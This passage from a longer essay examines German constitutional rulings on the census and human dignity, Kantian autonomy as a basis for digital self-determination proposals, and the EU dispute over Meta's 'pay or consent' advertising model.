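The Court upheld the census itself, finding that the answers alone could not produce personality profiles. It would have judged differently if officials could link the answers to other government records, for instance through a personal identification number. It also told parliament to add safeguards. Officials had to inform people of their rights in writing and keep names apart from the other answers, and census-takers could not work close to their own homes.

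The Court declared section 9(1) to (3) of the census law void. Section 9(1) let municipalities use the answers to correct their registers of residents. The law forbade using this information against the person concerned, but the registry offices had to share data with other authorities, and nobody could foresee where the information would end up. Section 9(2) let the statistical offices pass individual records without names to ministries and other public bodies, and section 9(3) let them pass such records to municipalities for planning. The recipients could often have easily worked out whom a record described, and the law did not make clear whether they could use the records for administration as well as statistics. The Court upheld section 9(4), which allowed transfers for scientific purposes without names or addresses, because scientists are generally not interested in who the individuals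 are.

These provisions failed because they mixed purposes or left them unclear. The Court did not find in either case that the state had treated anyone as a mere object.

### Dürig's formula and Kant's

German lawyers call this test the object formula and usually credit it to the constitutional scholar Günter Dürig. In a 1956 article, Dürig wrote that it violates human dignity to make an actual human being the object of a state procedure. He also wrote of degrading someone to a mere means or a replaceable quantity. This is very close to Kant's ban on using people merely as means and his contrast between dignity and price. But von der Pfordten (2009) notes in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* that Dürig never refers to Kant when he interprets dignity. The English translations of the two census decisions do not mention Kant either.

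Both Kant and Christian natural law influenced the dignity clause. According to Schlag (2013), in *Die Menschenwürde als oberster Konstitutionsbegriff im säkularen Staat*, the drafters of the Basic Law wanted a new start after the Nazi regime and meant to make clear that the state exists for the sake of human beings. Probably the wording is largely Kant's, while the reasons for adopting it were mixed.

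Von der Pfordten also points out that in the *Groundwork*, Kant connects dignity with the kingdom of ends and explains it as making laws for oneself, without relying on the Formula of Humanity. Later, in the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, Kant does say that a person's dignity consists in the fact that nobody may use them merely as a means (6:462), but the part on law has no significant discussion of dignity. Judges who hold that using a person as a mere object violates their dignity can therefore cite a passage in Kant, but that passage is about ethics, and Kant did not use dignity as a test for striking down statutes.

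### Is "mere object" too vague?

Every law applies to people whether they like it or not, so in some sense every taxpayer and every prisoner is an object of the state. The Federal Constitutional Court conceded this in its *Abhörurteil* (1970), which concerned a constitutional amendment allowing the state to intercept people's letters and calls secretly. It said that general formulas about treating people as mere objects can only indicate the direction in which to look for violations. People often have to submit to the law regardless of their interests, and this alone does not violate their dignity. For a violation, the treatment must also call their status as a subject into question in principle, or show an arbitrary disregard for their dignity. The way officials treat a person when carrying out the law must therefore express contempt for that person's worth before it counts as a violation.

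The Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three but struck down part of the statute implementing it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Klaas u.a. gegen Deutschland* (1978), the invalidated rule kept people from learning of the surveillance even when telling them afterwards would not have endangered its purpose. Dürig had written an expert opinion for the proceedings.

The dissenting judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), replied that the state may not treat a person like a thing, even with good intentions. On this point they were closer to Kant. A borrower who makes a false promise may like and respect the lender, but he still uses the lender merely as a means. Kant treats contempt as a separate wrong, so a test that requires contempt leaves out much of what the Formula of Humanity forbids.

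A later complaint was that the formula applies too broadly. Horst Dreier, a constitutional lawyer, argued in *Große Würde, kleine Münze* (FAZ, 2001) that appeals to dignity had become commonplace and that Dürig's formula did nothing to keep them rare. Teaching notes from the University of Bonn describe a related problem. Because German law treats any interference with dignity as a violation, lawyers must exclude every acceptable burden when they define what dignity covers. They may weigh competing interests at that stage, even though the law officially allows no weighing.

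The formula's defenders can point to cases where it gives a clear answer. In 2006 the Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state would be using the innocent passengers as objects to save others. Kant would also refuse to trade some lives for others in this way. The article *Menschenwürde als staatskritische Absolutheitsregel* (2006) argues that the Court made the formula more precise by adding that everyone has dignity whatever their qualities, achievements or mental condition. But this addition moves the law away from Kant, who bases dignity on the capacity for morality.

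The formula also framed the argument in the case reported as *Life imprisonment*. A trial court thought that a mandatory life sentence reduced a criminal to a mere object, because he could never hope to return to society. In 1977 the Constitutional Court accepted the principle and said that a human being must always remain an end in himself, but it upheld the sentence as long as prisoners keep a real chance of release. The judges used the formula to identify what mattered in the case but needed more than the formula to decide it, which is roughly the role the Court had described for it in 1970.

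The principle that the state must not treat a person as a mere object has been less helpful in surveillance cases. In 1984 the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case of a woman who regularly phoned and wrote to people in East Germany. She complained that spot checks on such communications degraded her to a mere object of state action. The Court tested the checks for proportionality and rejected her complaint.

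### An absolute value and a right that can be outweighed

Since dignity in Kant's sense has no equivalent, nothing can make up for violating it, and the same holds in German law. Will explains in *Christus oder Kant* that dignity cannot be balanced against anything, even another person's dignity, although this does not settle what dignity protects. Judges do weigh informational self-determination against public interests in nearly every case, so it cannot simply be an application of dignity in Kant's sense.

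The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this by separating an absolute core of private life from the rest. A constitutional amendment of 1998 had allowed the police to bug homes when investigating serious crimes. In the *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the Court upheld the amendment but held that such surveillance must not touch the core, however serious the crime. It also refined the test of 1970. Being the target of an investigation does not violate a person's dignity, the Court said, but treatment that calls their status as a subject into question does. When it reviewed federal police powers in 2016, the Court required an independent body to screen recordings from private homes, so that as far as possible the security authorities never hear what belongs to the core.

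Outside the core, protection depends on proportionality, a test in which the individual is in a weak position. Poscher (2010), in *Menschenwürde und Kernbereichsschutz*, asks how merely collecting and storing data could ever look excessive beside the aim of preventing attacks like those of 11 September 2001. The Court has since shown that it sometimes can. In February 2023 it ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police run automated analyses of their stored data, because the conditions were too loose. Such software can produce the kind of profile the Court feared in 1983.

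Kant's philosophy of law fits the part that judges can balance better than his account of dignity does, though not perfectly. The Court's argument about conformity helps with the secretly copied file, because if people know that such copying happens, some will give up choices they would otherwise have made. It is debatable whether this counts as constraint by another's choice, which a violation of innate right requires, since nobody stops them. The argument also does not cover a copy that nobody suspects.

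The Court and Kant justify limits on freedom differently. The Court describes a person who is bound to a community and must accept restrictions for its overriding interests. For Kant, the law may limit a person's freedom only to make it compatible with everyone else's. That reason does not seem to cover collecting statistics on how many Germans went camping, since no one's freedom appears to have depended on them.

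A Kantian could still defend a compulsory census. Kant's test for a just law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, not whether each citizen does (8:297). His example is a war tax. Citizens may not call it unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, but it would be unjust if it fell on some landowners and spared others of the same rank. Kant did not apply this test to censuses, and the Court did not rely on it. But a random sample of one per cent would probably pass, since everyone is equally likely to be selected. The Court gave a similar answer when it considered whether the sample treated people unequally.

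The same test explains how Kant could allow the state to fine the woman in Fürstenfeldbruck, even if a private researcher who forced her to answer would be using her merely as a means. Under Kant's philosophy of law, she has a vote in making the law if she counts as a full citizen, but she cannot veto the questionnaire. Kant denied women that vote (6:314).

### Is there such a right at all?

Some German scholars think the Court made a mistake in 1983. They commonly object that it gave people something like ownership of information, even though information arises between people and belongs to none of them. Svenja Behrendt, a legal scholar, thinks almost nobody holds the view this objection attacks. In *Volkszählungen und informationeller Grundrechtsschutz*, she grants that a few early decisions by the Court's other senate cited the property clause of the Basic Law, but argues that the Court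 never claimed that control over data was as strong as ownership.

Behrendt thinks the main problem is that the judgment allows two readings. On the first, any processing of someone's personal data interferes with their right, so the state always needs a justification. On the second, processing interferes with the right only if the data or their use affect the person's personality. She finds signs of the second reading in the Court's decisions on automatic number-plate checks. The second reading is odd, though, because the state needs a statute only if it interferes with a right, yet a statute that limits the data to a harmless use would mean there was no interference.

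Behrendt also rejects the first reading, although it avoids this puzzle. If people had a right against any processing of information about them, they would also have a right not to be perceived by others. In her view, a basic right must answer an attack on someone's claim to respect as an equal. Noticing a person is no such attack, which explains well why it is innocent to look out of the window to see whether people are wearing coats. In *Entzauberung des Rechts auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2023), she concludes that informational self-determination is not a basic right.

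Behrendt still wants people protected. She would judge data collection mainly by its intended use and by the other rights which that use affects. An employer who learns that a worker is pregnant may use the same knowledge to congratulate her or to dismiss her. Behrendt would have ruled out the Nazi regime's special count of Jews in 1939 because no legitimate state task required it and the risk of abuse was obvious. Since nobody can be sure how others will later use a record, she also keeps the duties to secure data, delete what is no longer needed and, where necessary, make records anonymous.

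In practice this comes close to what the Court demanded in 1983. The two differ mainly over harmless uses. On the first reading of the judgment, the state must justify keeping any record about a person, while on Behrendt's view a person can object to a record's existence only if they can object to how the state obtains, protects or uses it.

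## Digital self-determination: is control over one's data what Kant meant by autonomy?

The German right to informational self-determination binds the state, and people can enforce it in court. Since about 2018, lawyers, policy researchers and Swiss officials have worked on a broader and looser idea, digital self-determination, which some of them trace to Kant. They want people to have a say over data about them wherever the data go, including to companies and aid agencies.

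### The proposal

Remolina and Findlay (2021), in *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, ask whether people can still determine themselves in a society that depends on data. They start from older theories of self-determination and note that current views range from treating data as property to sharing them for the good of a community. Verhulst (2023), in *Operationalizing digital self-determination*, turned the idea into a policy proposal. He defines it as the principle of respecting and enforcing "people's and peoples' agency, rights, interests, preferences, and expectations" from the collection of data to their reuse, in a way that benefits all parties. He includes "peoples'" because he wants communities as well as individuals to have a say.

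Verhulst thinks data could do far more good than they do, and he blames three imbalances:

- **Data asymmetry:** people who could put data to good use cannot get them, such as researchers who want a phone company's location records to help plan aid during a mass migration.
- **Information asymmetry:** the company knows what it holds and what it does with the records, but its customers do not.
- **Agency asymmetry:** one side, usually the weaker, has no say. His example is children, who can do little about the daily tracking of their movements and messages, and neither can their carers.

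In *Advancing Agency*, Marcucci and Verhulst extend the idea of agency asymmetry to artificial intelligence, where people rarely help shape the systems that inform decisions about them.

The remedies for these imbalances can conflict. Researchers benefit if more people can see the phone company's records, but customers who are given a say over access may use it to keep researchers out. Verhulst hopes that the parties can negotiate terms that suit everyone. Sometimes no such terms will exist, and he does not specify in his definition whose interests should then come first.

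He does not think consent is enough. People usually have to accept or refuse a whole package, they rarely learn about later uses, and one person's agreement can affect a group that nobody asked. He also rejects ownership of data, because it would shut out uses that benefit the public. Software that lets people manage their own permissions might hand control to whoever runs it.

Verhulst's main example is data about migrants. In 2013 the UN refugee agency launched a system at a camp in Malawi that stores refugees' fingerprints and scans of their irises and faces. Staff use it to check who may receive food, housing and spending money. Another tool analyses news, videos and social media posts to predict where migrants will arrive, so that aid organisations can prepare. Verhulst accepts that such systems can help people, but migrants often do not know about them or cannot refuse them, and some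 become test subjects for new technology.

Verhulst proposes several instruments. In a data assembly, residents, officials and data specialists work out together when an organisation may reuse data, as they did in New York in 2020. Data stewards inside organisations would look for responsible uses, and intermediaries would negotiate for people who have little bargaining power. Charters and codes of conduct would set the terms, and a monitoring body could punish members who broke the code. Trusted data spaces would let people share data while keeping some control over them. He also hopes these instruments will make dominant intermediaries unnecessary, although they would create new intermediaries. He recognises the danger in this and leaves it to further research.

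Findlay (2022), in *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, moves further away from law. He describes the idea as a form of self-regulation by consent, and contrasts it with approaches that rely on rights, sovereignty or ownership. In some cases, he says, it may only involve telling people where their data are. That would be much weaker than the German right, because a refugee who knows where her iris scan is may still be unable to do anything about it.

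### What Verhulst takes from Kant

Verhulst says people often attribute the term "self-determination" to Kant. On his account, Kant wrote in the 19th century that humans are "moral agents" who put rules above their own needs and emotions "because of an innate feeling of social 'duty'". Verhulst adds that Kant wanted people to respect each other's dignity and autonomy, treat individuals as ends rather than means, and be able to remain *eigengesetzlich*, which he translates as "autonomous". Jaume-Palasí (2018), in *Self-Determination in a Networked Society*, also connects the subject to Kant, through the idea that moral agents must be able to bear responsibility.

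The date is wrong, since Kant's main works on ethics all appeared before 1800. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Kant's Legacy* credits the *Groundwork* with turning autonomy from a political concept into a moral one. Before that, the word mainly described cities and states that made their own laws. Verhulst also wants communities to govern their data, and the older political meaning fits that aim better than Kant's does.

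The German word *eigengesetzlich* means "following its own laws". The sociologist Max Weber used the related noun for areas of life, such as the economy, that develop by a logic of their own. Kant's word is *Autonomie*, from the Greek for "self" and "law". Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, count 25 uses of it in the *Groundwork*. Kant also once calls the will *selbstgesetzgebend*, or "self-legislating" (4:431). Verhulst cites no passage where Kant wrote *eigengesetzlich*, and credits the point to a 2000 article by the political theorist Kimberly Hutchings. The word could mislead readers by suggesting that each person lives by private laws, whereas for Kant a law that I give myself must hold for everyone.

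Kant uses the German word for self-determination, *Selbstbestimmung*, when he writes that an end is what serves the will as the objective ground of its self-determination (4:427). But he is explaining how a rational being sets itself to act, not claiming that people should arrange their own affairs. Kleingeld and Willaschek note that many people now understand autonomy as self-determination, but say that this was not part of what Kant meant.

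Verhulst's account of duty is further from Kant's text. Kant defines duty as the necessity of an action from respect for the law (4:400). Respect is a feeling, but he says reason produces it, unlike feelings of inclination or fear (4:401n). He rejects the theory that a moral sense is the source of duty, because feelings vary too much between people to give everyone the same standard (4:442). He also holds that people have duties to themselves, so duty is not always social.

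The word "innate" has some basis in Kant, though. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he lists moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings and respect as natural predispositions that everyone has (6:399). On his account, they make people receptive to duty, and someone who lacked them could not feel its force. But reason still determines what people's duties are.

Verhulst also leaves out the word "merely". A ban on using people as means at all would rule out most uses of personal data, including a doctor's use of a patient's file to earn her salary. Verhulst cites the *Metaphysics of Morals* for the duty to respect dignity and autonomy. Kant does say there that everyone must acknowledge the dignity of others (6:462). But Baiasu (2023) points out in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?* that the principle of autonomy gradually disappears from Kant's later writings, so the *Groundwork* would have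 been a better source.

These slips make it harder to tell what Kant is supposed to contribute to the proposal, though none of them shows that the proposal is bad.

### Who makes the moral law?

Most readers think Kant held that each of us gives the moral law to ourselves. Philosophers influenced by Hegel have found a paradox in this. If I have a reason to impose the law on myself, that reason already binds me, so I did not impose it. If I have no reason, my decision is arbitrary, and I could presumably cancel the law tomorrow.

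Korsgaard nevertheless makes self-legislation the source of obligation. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. They find these reasons in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a doctor. But people need such identities only because they are human beings who have to act for reasons. Anyone who values a particular identity must therefore value their own humanity too, and Korsgaard argues that they must then value everyone else's. She later argued that people need the moral law to be unified agents.

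O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, objects that Korsgaard cannot justify the standards people use to examine their practical identities. If people also make those standards themselves, he thinks, the whole structure's authority is arbitrary. This is a serious objection to her explanation of why morality binds us, but it doesn't affect her description of how people decide what to do.

Realist readers of Kant avoid the paradox by denying that anyone makes the moral law. Guyer grounds the law in the value of freedom, and Wood grounds it in the value of humanity. Wood therefore takes Kant's language of self-legislation to describe a way of regarding the law, which has authority whatever we decide.

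Kleingeld and Willaschek think both sides have misread Kant. They distinguish the Moral Law, the single supreme principle of morality, from particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. They argue that Kant never clearly says we legislate the Moral Law. On their reading, it is a basic principle of reason that doesn't rest on a deeper one, rather like the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Autonomy concerns the particular laws. When we test a maxim, we only imagine making it a law for everyone. Kant writes that we must act "as if" our maxims were to serve as universal laws (4:438).

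This removes the paradox, because someone who only imagines legislating has no law to repeal. It also explains why Kant says that the principle of autonomy *commands* autonomy (4:440). Some passages fit less easily, such as Kant's mention of "the law that we impose upon ourselves" (4:401n), where Kleingeld and Willaschek have to take "the law" to mean any particular moral law. In support, they point out that the same note gives "integrity and so forth" as examples. They do not claim to have ruled out the usual reading, and Kleingeld repeats in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law* (2023) that their main thesis is negative. In *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, Kleingeld also uses Kant's lectures on law and politics to explain his idea of autonomy.

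On all these readings, the moral law is the same for everyone, and people cannot change it to suit their plans the way they can change the settings on their phones. Korsgaard comes closest to what Verhulst needs, because in her account people act on descriptions of themselves that they value. But a practical identity is a description that a person adopts, so if a shop's database lists a customer as a "budget buyer", that label gives the customer no reason to do anything.

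### Personal autonomy in Kant's ethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes moral autonomy, which it traces to Kant, from personal autonomy. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought the two were related only very indirectly. If he was right, supporters of digital self-determination want something that Kant's idea of autonomy does not provide.

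O'Neill largely agrees. She contrasts the modern idea, which she calls individual autonomy, with the principled autonomy she finds in Kant, which means acting on principles that everyone could adopt. In medicine, she argues, patients' autonomy usually amounts to informed consent, the right to accept or refuse what a doctor offers. A patient can use that right thoughtlessly or selfishly, so using it is not in itself an exercise of principled autonomy.

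O'Neill still has a reason to value consent. Not everyone could adopt principles of deceiving or coercing others, and asking people properly is a safeguard against both. On her view, the important duties fall on the person who asks. If a website operator wants to track visitors, someone applying her approach would first ask whether the operator misleads or pressures them, and only then how many choices they have.

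Hill also distinguishes Kant's autonomy, which belongs to every rational will, from a person's right to make decisions about their own life. But he thinks Kant's principles support such a right, at least for morally permissible decisions, because manipulating or threatening someone fails to respect them as a rational agent. This seems a better Kantian basis for control over personal data, because it gives people a claim against interference without equating that claim with what Kant called autonomy.

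Taylor (2005), in *Kantian Personal Autonomy*, looks for personal autonomy in Kant's duties to perfect oneself and to help others. Formosa (2013), in *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy*, objects that this leaves out what most people mean by personal autonomy, which is pursuing one's own merely permissible ends. He proposes a single account that covers both kinds of autonomy.

Formosa distinguishes having autonomy from using it. Every rational being has an autonomous will, but people exercise their autonomy only when they make respect for everyone's dignity a condition of whatever else they pursue. Suppose I want to spend the weekend painting a landscape. This end can come from desire rather than duty, and I still choose it autonomously if I would give it up as soon as it conflicted with anyone's dignity. My choice then gives you a reason to help me, for instance by buying me a canvas,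 but no reason to paint a landscape yourself.

Formosa supports this with Kant's later book on religion, in which Kant distinguishes good people from bad by whether they make morality the condition of self-love or self-love the condition of morality (6:36). Formosa's account makes room in Kant's ethics for ordinary choices, including choices about data. Someone who posts her running times online because she enjoys comparing them can be willing autonomously. But the account covers less than personal autonomy as most people understand it. A burglar who plans his life around burglary lives by his own values, yet on Formosa's account he does not will autonomously.

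Formosa also thinks that upbringing and social pressure affect how well people can will autonomously. In one of his examples, Angela and Betty have both learned to believe that their worth depends on being conventionally beautiful. Betty meets the standard and thinks well of herself, while Angela does not. He argues that Betty is no more autonomous than Angela, because both live by the same false idea of their worth. Complete control over every photograph of herself would not make Betty more autonomous in his sense if she used it to post only the ones that won approval.

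### From autonomy to control over data

Verhulst does not set out a step-by-step argument from Kant to control over data. Filling in the gaps, it might run:

1. Every rational being has autonomy.
2. Autonomy is the ground of dignity, so everyone must respect autonomous beings.
3. Respecting autonomous beings means letting them decide what happens to whatever is part of them.
4. In a digital society, data about people are part of them.
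5. Therefore, people should decide what happens to data about them.

The first two premises are Kant's (4:436). The argument fails at the third, which sounds plausible if "autonomy" means personal autonomy. But the first two premises are about autonomy in Kant's sense, so he can accept them and reject the third.

One of Kant's examples helps show that collecting data about people cannot take away their autonomy in his sense. A prince threatens to execute a man unless he testifies falsely against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say whether he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to (5:30). Now suppose that the prince's officers also read all his letters and follow him everywhere. He has lost nearly all control over information about himself, but he can still refuse to lie. People who say that tracking destroys autonomy must therefore mean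 personal autonomy.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. Verhulst writes that data and individuals are "mutually constitutive" and infers that control over how data represent someone is a matter of individual liberty. But a false entry in a patient's medical file is about her without being part of her, and she loses nothing of herself when the hospital deletes it. Verhulst needs only the more modest claim that what others do with data can change how someone is able to live.

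The best repair drops autonomy in Kant's sense and starts from the Formula of Humanity:

1. Everyone must treat humanity, which includes the capacity to set and pursue ends, always also as an end.
2. People can exercise this capacity properly only under certain conditions. For example, they need to know roughly what they are choosing between, and others must not manipulate or threaten them.
3. Some ways of collecting and using data damage these conditions.
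4. Therefore, nobody may collect or use data in those ways, and people should have the control over data that they need to protect the conditions.

Formosa, in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, supports the first half of this argument. He stresses that people's rational capacities are vulnerable, and holds that respect requires us both to promote them and not to interfere with them. He does not apply this to data. The third premise depends on facts that differ between practices. A man who secretly tracks his former partner's phone may frighten her out of visiting her friends. A shop that counts how many umbrellas it sells to its regular customers probably does no such damage.

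This conclusion is weaker than the one Verhulst wants, because it makes control only a means of protection, and other means sometimes work better. Patients may be safer if the law forbids insurers to use their genetic test results than if each patient has to negotiate with an insurer. The duties also differ in strength, since not deceiving or coercing people is a perfect duty, while helping them develop and use their capacities is an imperfect one. So a customer can insist that a company not trick her into sharing data, but the Formula of Humanity does not entitle her to every privacy setting that might be useful.

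Verhulst does not apply Kant's principles to the camp in Malawi, but the repaired argument fits it well. If refugees can get food only by giving their fingerprints, they can hardly refuse, so their agreement is weak evidence that anyone has respected them. The agency may still have a good reason to check who receives rations. Under the argument, it would then have to explain the system, offer another way to prove identity where it can, and not pass the scans to anyone who might use them against the refugees. Without these safeguards, a family might avoid registering and go hungry. A charter the refugees helped write would be worth having, but it would not make up for the lack of another way to get food.

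The repaired argument does not cover the secretly copied file if the copying never affects the data subject's choices. A Kantian who objects to the copying needs a different argument, such as that the copier deceived someone or used the data subject merely as a means.

### Data about several people

Suppose two sisters have exchanged messages for years about their mother's illness. One wants to delete the messages, the other wants to keep them, and their mother wishes they had written nothing down. The messages are about all three. If people should decide what happens to data about them, each of the three should decide, but they disagree. Appealing to autonomy cannot settle the disagreement, because they all have it equally.

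The problem grows when researchers combine data. Verhulst notes that they have used location-tagged Twitter posts to identify migrants' routes. A migrant who posts publicly may not mind, but a few people's posts can reveal a route that many others depend on. A border force could use the results to stop those others, who have no posts to delete and have not been asked for their consent.

Findlay replies that data were never purely individual, but are messages between people. He wants communities to manage them in "safe" digital spaces, where data subjects and data users both have a duty to respect each other's legitimate interests. His account describes the sisters' messages better than ownership does, but he does not say how to resolve their disagreement. A duty on data subjects also needs limits. Kant's duty to help others might give a patient a reason to share her records with medical researchers,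 but it does not give the researchers a right to them, because an imperfect duty leaves her some choice about whom to help and how.

Verhulst proposes data assemblies, which he says can secure "responsibly informed consent from the public". An assembly can point out risks to a group that no individual would think of, but it cannot give genuine consent for people who were not there, since they might have refused. It might help a legislature apply Kant's test of whether a whole people could agree to a law. But a company is not a legislature, and even with an assembly's approval it may still be using some people merely as means.

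Kant thinks that a close friend must not pass on a secret without express permission, even to someone the friend considers equally reliable (6:472). He also condemns deliberately spreading information that damages someone's honour, even if it is true, because this lessens respect for humanity in general (6:466). In both cases the duty falls on whoever has information about another person, and it does not depend on who owns the information or on whether it concerns only one person.

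Kant's idea of autonomy is more useful for shared data than for individual control. Each sister can ask whether she could will her maxim as a law for everyone who has letters from someone they love. A maxim of publishing such letters whenever it pays would probably fail, since people who knew of it would stop confiding in one another. A maxim of keeping the letters and showing them to nobody without the others' agreement would probably pass, as would a maxim of deleting one's own copies. Each sister may therefore keep her copies privately or delete them, but neither may delete the other's, and their mother cannot insist that they destroy everything.

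## Meta's choice between consent and payment

Verhulst complains that people who are asked for consent usually have to accept or refuse a whole package. In November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began asking adults in Europe either to let it use their personal data for targeted advertising or to pay a monthly fee to see no ads. Regulators, consumer groups and Meta still disagree about whether people who accept the tracking on these terms really consent to it.

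### The dispute

For most of the time since 2018, Meta had treated personalised advertising as part of its service, so anyone who accepted the terms and conditions also accepted the tracking. The EU's Court of Justice largely rejected this approach in July 2023. It held that users must be free to refuse tracking without giving up the service altogether, and that Meta should offer an equivalent service without tracking to anyone who refuses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta relies largely on that phrase to defend making users choose between consent and payment.

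The fee was €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in the phone apps, where Apple and Google take a share, until Meta lowered it in November 2024. Meta's latest compliance report (2026) lists prices of €5.99 and €7.99, plus €4 or €5 for each additional Facebook or Instagram account. Someone with one Facebook and one Instagram account who subscribes on the web therefore pays €9.99 a month, or about €120 a year.

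The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave its opinion on such schemes on 17 April 2024. It concluded that in most cases large platforms will not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and a fee. It advised them to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data. The Board did not rule out fees, but it warned against making data protection something that people have to pay for.

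The European Commission then acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on the largest platforms. The DMA requires them to get consent, as the GDPR defines it, before they combine personal data from different services. People who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative. The Commission found that Meta's two options did not meet this requirement and fined the company €200 million in April 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). Barczentewicz, in *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert*, calls the fine relatively low, given a possible maximum of €15.2 billion.

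The decision covered only March to November 2024, because by then Meta had added a free option with "less personalized ads". In January 2026 Meta changed the choice screens again under pressure from the Commission. Users now first choose between subscribing and using the service "free of charge with ads". Those who choose ads click "Agree" and must then pick personalised or less personalised ads. Meta compares this second choice to a dimmer switch.

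BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, objects in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) that Meta still keeps the less personalised option off the first screen. In Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), three campaign groups call the new arrangement "consent-consent-or-pay", because even the less personalised ads depend on data such as what a user looks at. They want all three options shown side by side, and a free option that uses no personal data.

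British regulators have been friendlier to Meta. When the company began asking British users for consent, the Information Commissioner's Office welcomed the move and acknowledged that platforms need to operate commercially (ICO, 2025).

In March 2026 the Commission was still examining the January changes, according to *Meta's refined 'pay or consent' model still falls short* (Crofts, 2026). Meta has appealed against the fine, and *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change the consent rules themselves. Websites that want to track visitors would have to let them refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for six months. Browsers could eventually send people's choices automatically. The proposal would not settle whether a company may charge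 people who refuse.

### Legal consent and genuine consent

The GDPR's conditions for consent resemble Kleingeld's conditions for genuine consent, although she does not discuss the regulation.

| Under the GDPR | What it requires | Closest condition in Kleingeld's account |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A real choice, with no detriment for refusing | No coercion, and no exploitation of dire need |
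| Specific | Agreement to each distinct purpose | Agreement to serve this end in this particular way |
| Informed | Clear information about who wants the data and why | Understanding of the end, the planned use and what it involves |
| Unambiguous | A clear act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count | Actual agreement, though perhaps not always explicit |
| Easy to withdraw | Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing | The agent must accept a refusal |
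| Children | For online services, a parent's agreement below an age of 13 to 16, depending on the country | Competence and maturity |
| The company's motive | No requirement | The agent must make the use conditional on consent as a matter of moral principle |

The law is stricter than Kleingeld on some points. A company must be able to prove that it has consent, while she excuses an agent who is mistaken through no fault of their own. The law is more permissive in that a company can sometimes rely on another legal ground instead of asking for consent.

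Consent does not make every use of personal data lawful either. BEUC cites the Court of Justice's ruling that Meta must limit the amount and type of personal data it uses for advertising, and how long it keeps them. These limits work like Fahmy's consent-insensitive duties, since users cannot waive them by clicking "Agree". But Fahmy's duties forbid killing and degrading people, and keeping someone's browsing history for too long seems to do neither.

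### An offer or a form of pressure?

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse off than they would normally be or ought to be. Whether Meta's original options were offers therefore depends on the point of comparison. Compared with having no Facebook account, both were offers, because each gave users something they would otherwise have lacked. But if users had a right not to be tracked without consent, Meta was charging them for something that was already theirs. EDRi takes the second view in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), writing that Meta forces people to "pay for their right to privacy" or accept surveillance.

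Each comparison is partly right. People have a right not to be tracked without a legal ground, but they have no right to a free social network. Suppose Meta charged every European €5.99 and tracked nobody. Some users would leave, but Meta would not be pressuring them into being tracked. It seems strange that adding a no-fee version with tracking should make anyone less free. This is a good argument for Meta, and it works well for someone deciding whether to open an account.

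The argument that users can always leave works less well for someone who joined Facebook in 2010. She has years of photographs and messages there, and her daughter's football club posts its match times nowhere else. She built this up before there was a fee, and she can't take her friends with her if she leaves. When Meta introduced the fee, she had to pay, accept the tracking or lose much of what she had. The Court of Justice has said that a company's dominant position does not rule out valid consent but does matter in deciding whether people gave it freely. The argument is weaker still if Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, as the EU preliminarily found in 2026, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

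Kant's theory does not clearly condemn the fee. Few people need Instagram as badly as Kleingeld's sweatshop workers need their wages. Kant's philosophy of law has no obvious counterpart to the GDPR's rule that refusing consent must bring no detriment, since in ordinary trade anyone who refuses a deal goes without its benefits. The European regulators rely on a concern about unequal power that goes beyond anything Kant says about contracts.

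The free option has reduced the pressure to consent, because people can now refuse full tracking without paying. However, Meta warns those who choose less personalised ads that ad breaks may interrupt their browsing. BEUC objects that having less data does not make these breaks necessary. That is technically true, but Meta may earn less from each less personalised ad and use the breaks to make up the difference. In that case, users are giving some of their attention in exchange for the service. If the breaks are mainly meant to make the option unpleasant, they are a penalty for refusing. Figures on Meta's revenue from the breaks would help to tell which it is.

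### What someone who clicks "Agree" knows

Most people know that Facebook makes money by showing them ads, so they know broadly what end they serve. On Kleingeld's account, their consent must also cover the particular way the company uses them, and many users probably have only a vague idea of that.

Suppose a woman who has agreed to Meta's "personalised ads" reads about infertility on a clinic's website, and the clinic's software sends Meta a record of her visit. O'Neill has argued in her work on medical ethics that people consent to an action under a description, and that their consent does not extend to everything else that is true of the action. The woman agreed to see ads that match her interests, such as the offers for running shoes that she likes. It does not follow that she agreed to Meta using her clinic visit to choose ads, even though that is one way to match them to her interests.

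Meta does have settings for controlling what its advertising partners pass on and a tool that explains why a user is seeing a particular ad, and a patient reader could learn a good deal from them. But BEUC points out that the consent screens describe the benefits of personalised ads without mentioning the tracking behind them. This falls short of two standards that BEUC quotes. The European Data Protection Board's opinion requires companies to tell users about processing "of which they may not be aware". Under the Court of Justice's *Orange Romania* judgment of 2020, the information must let people easily work out the consequences of agreeing.

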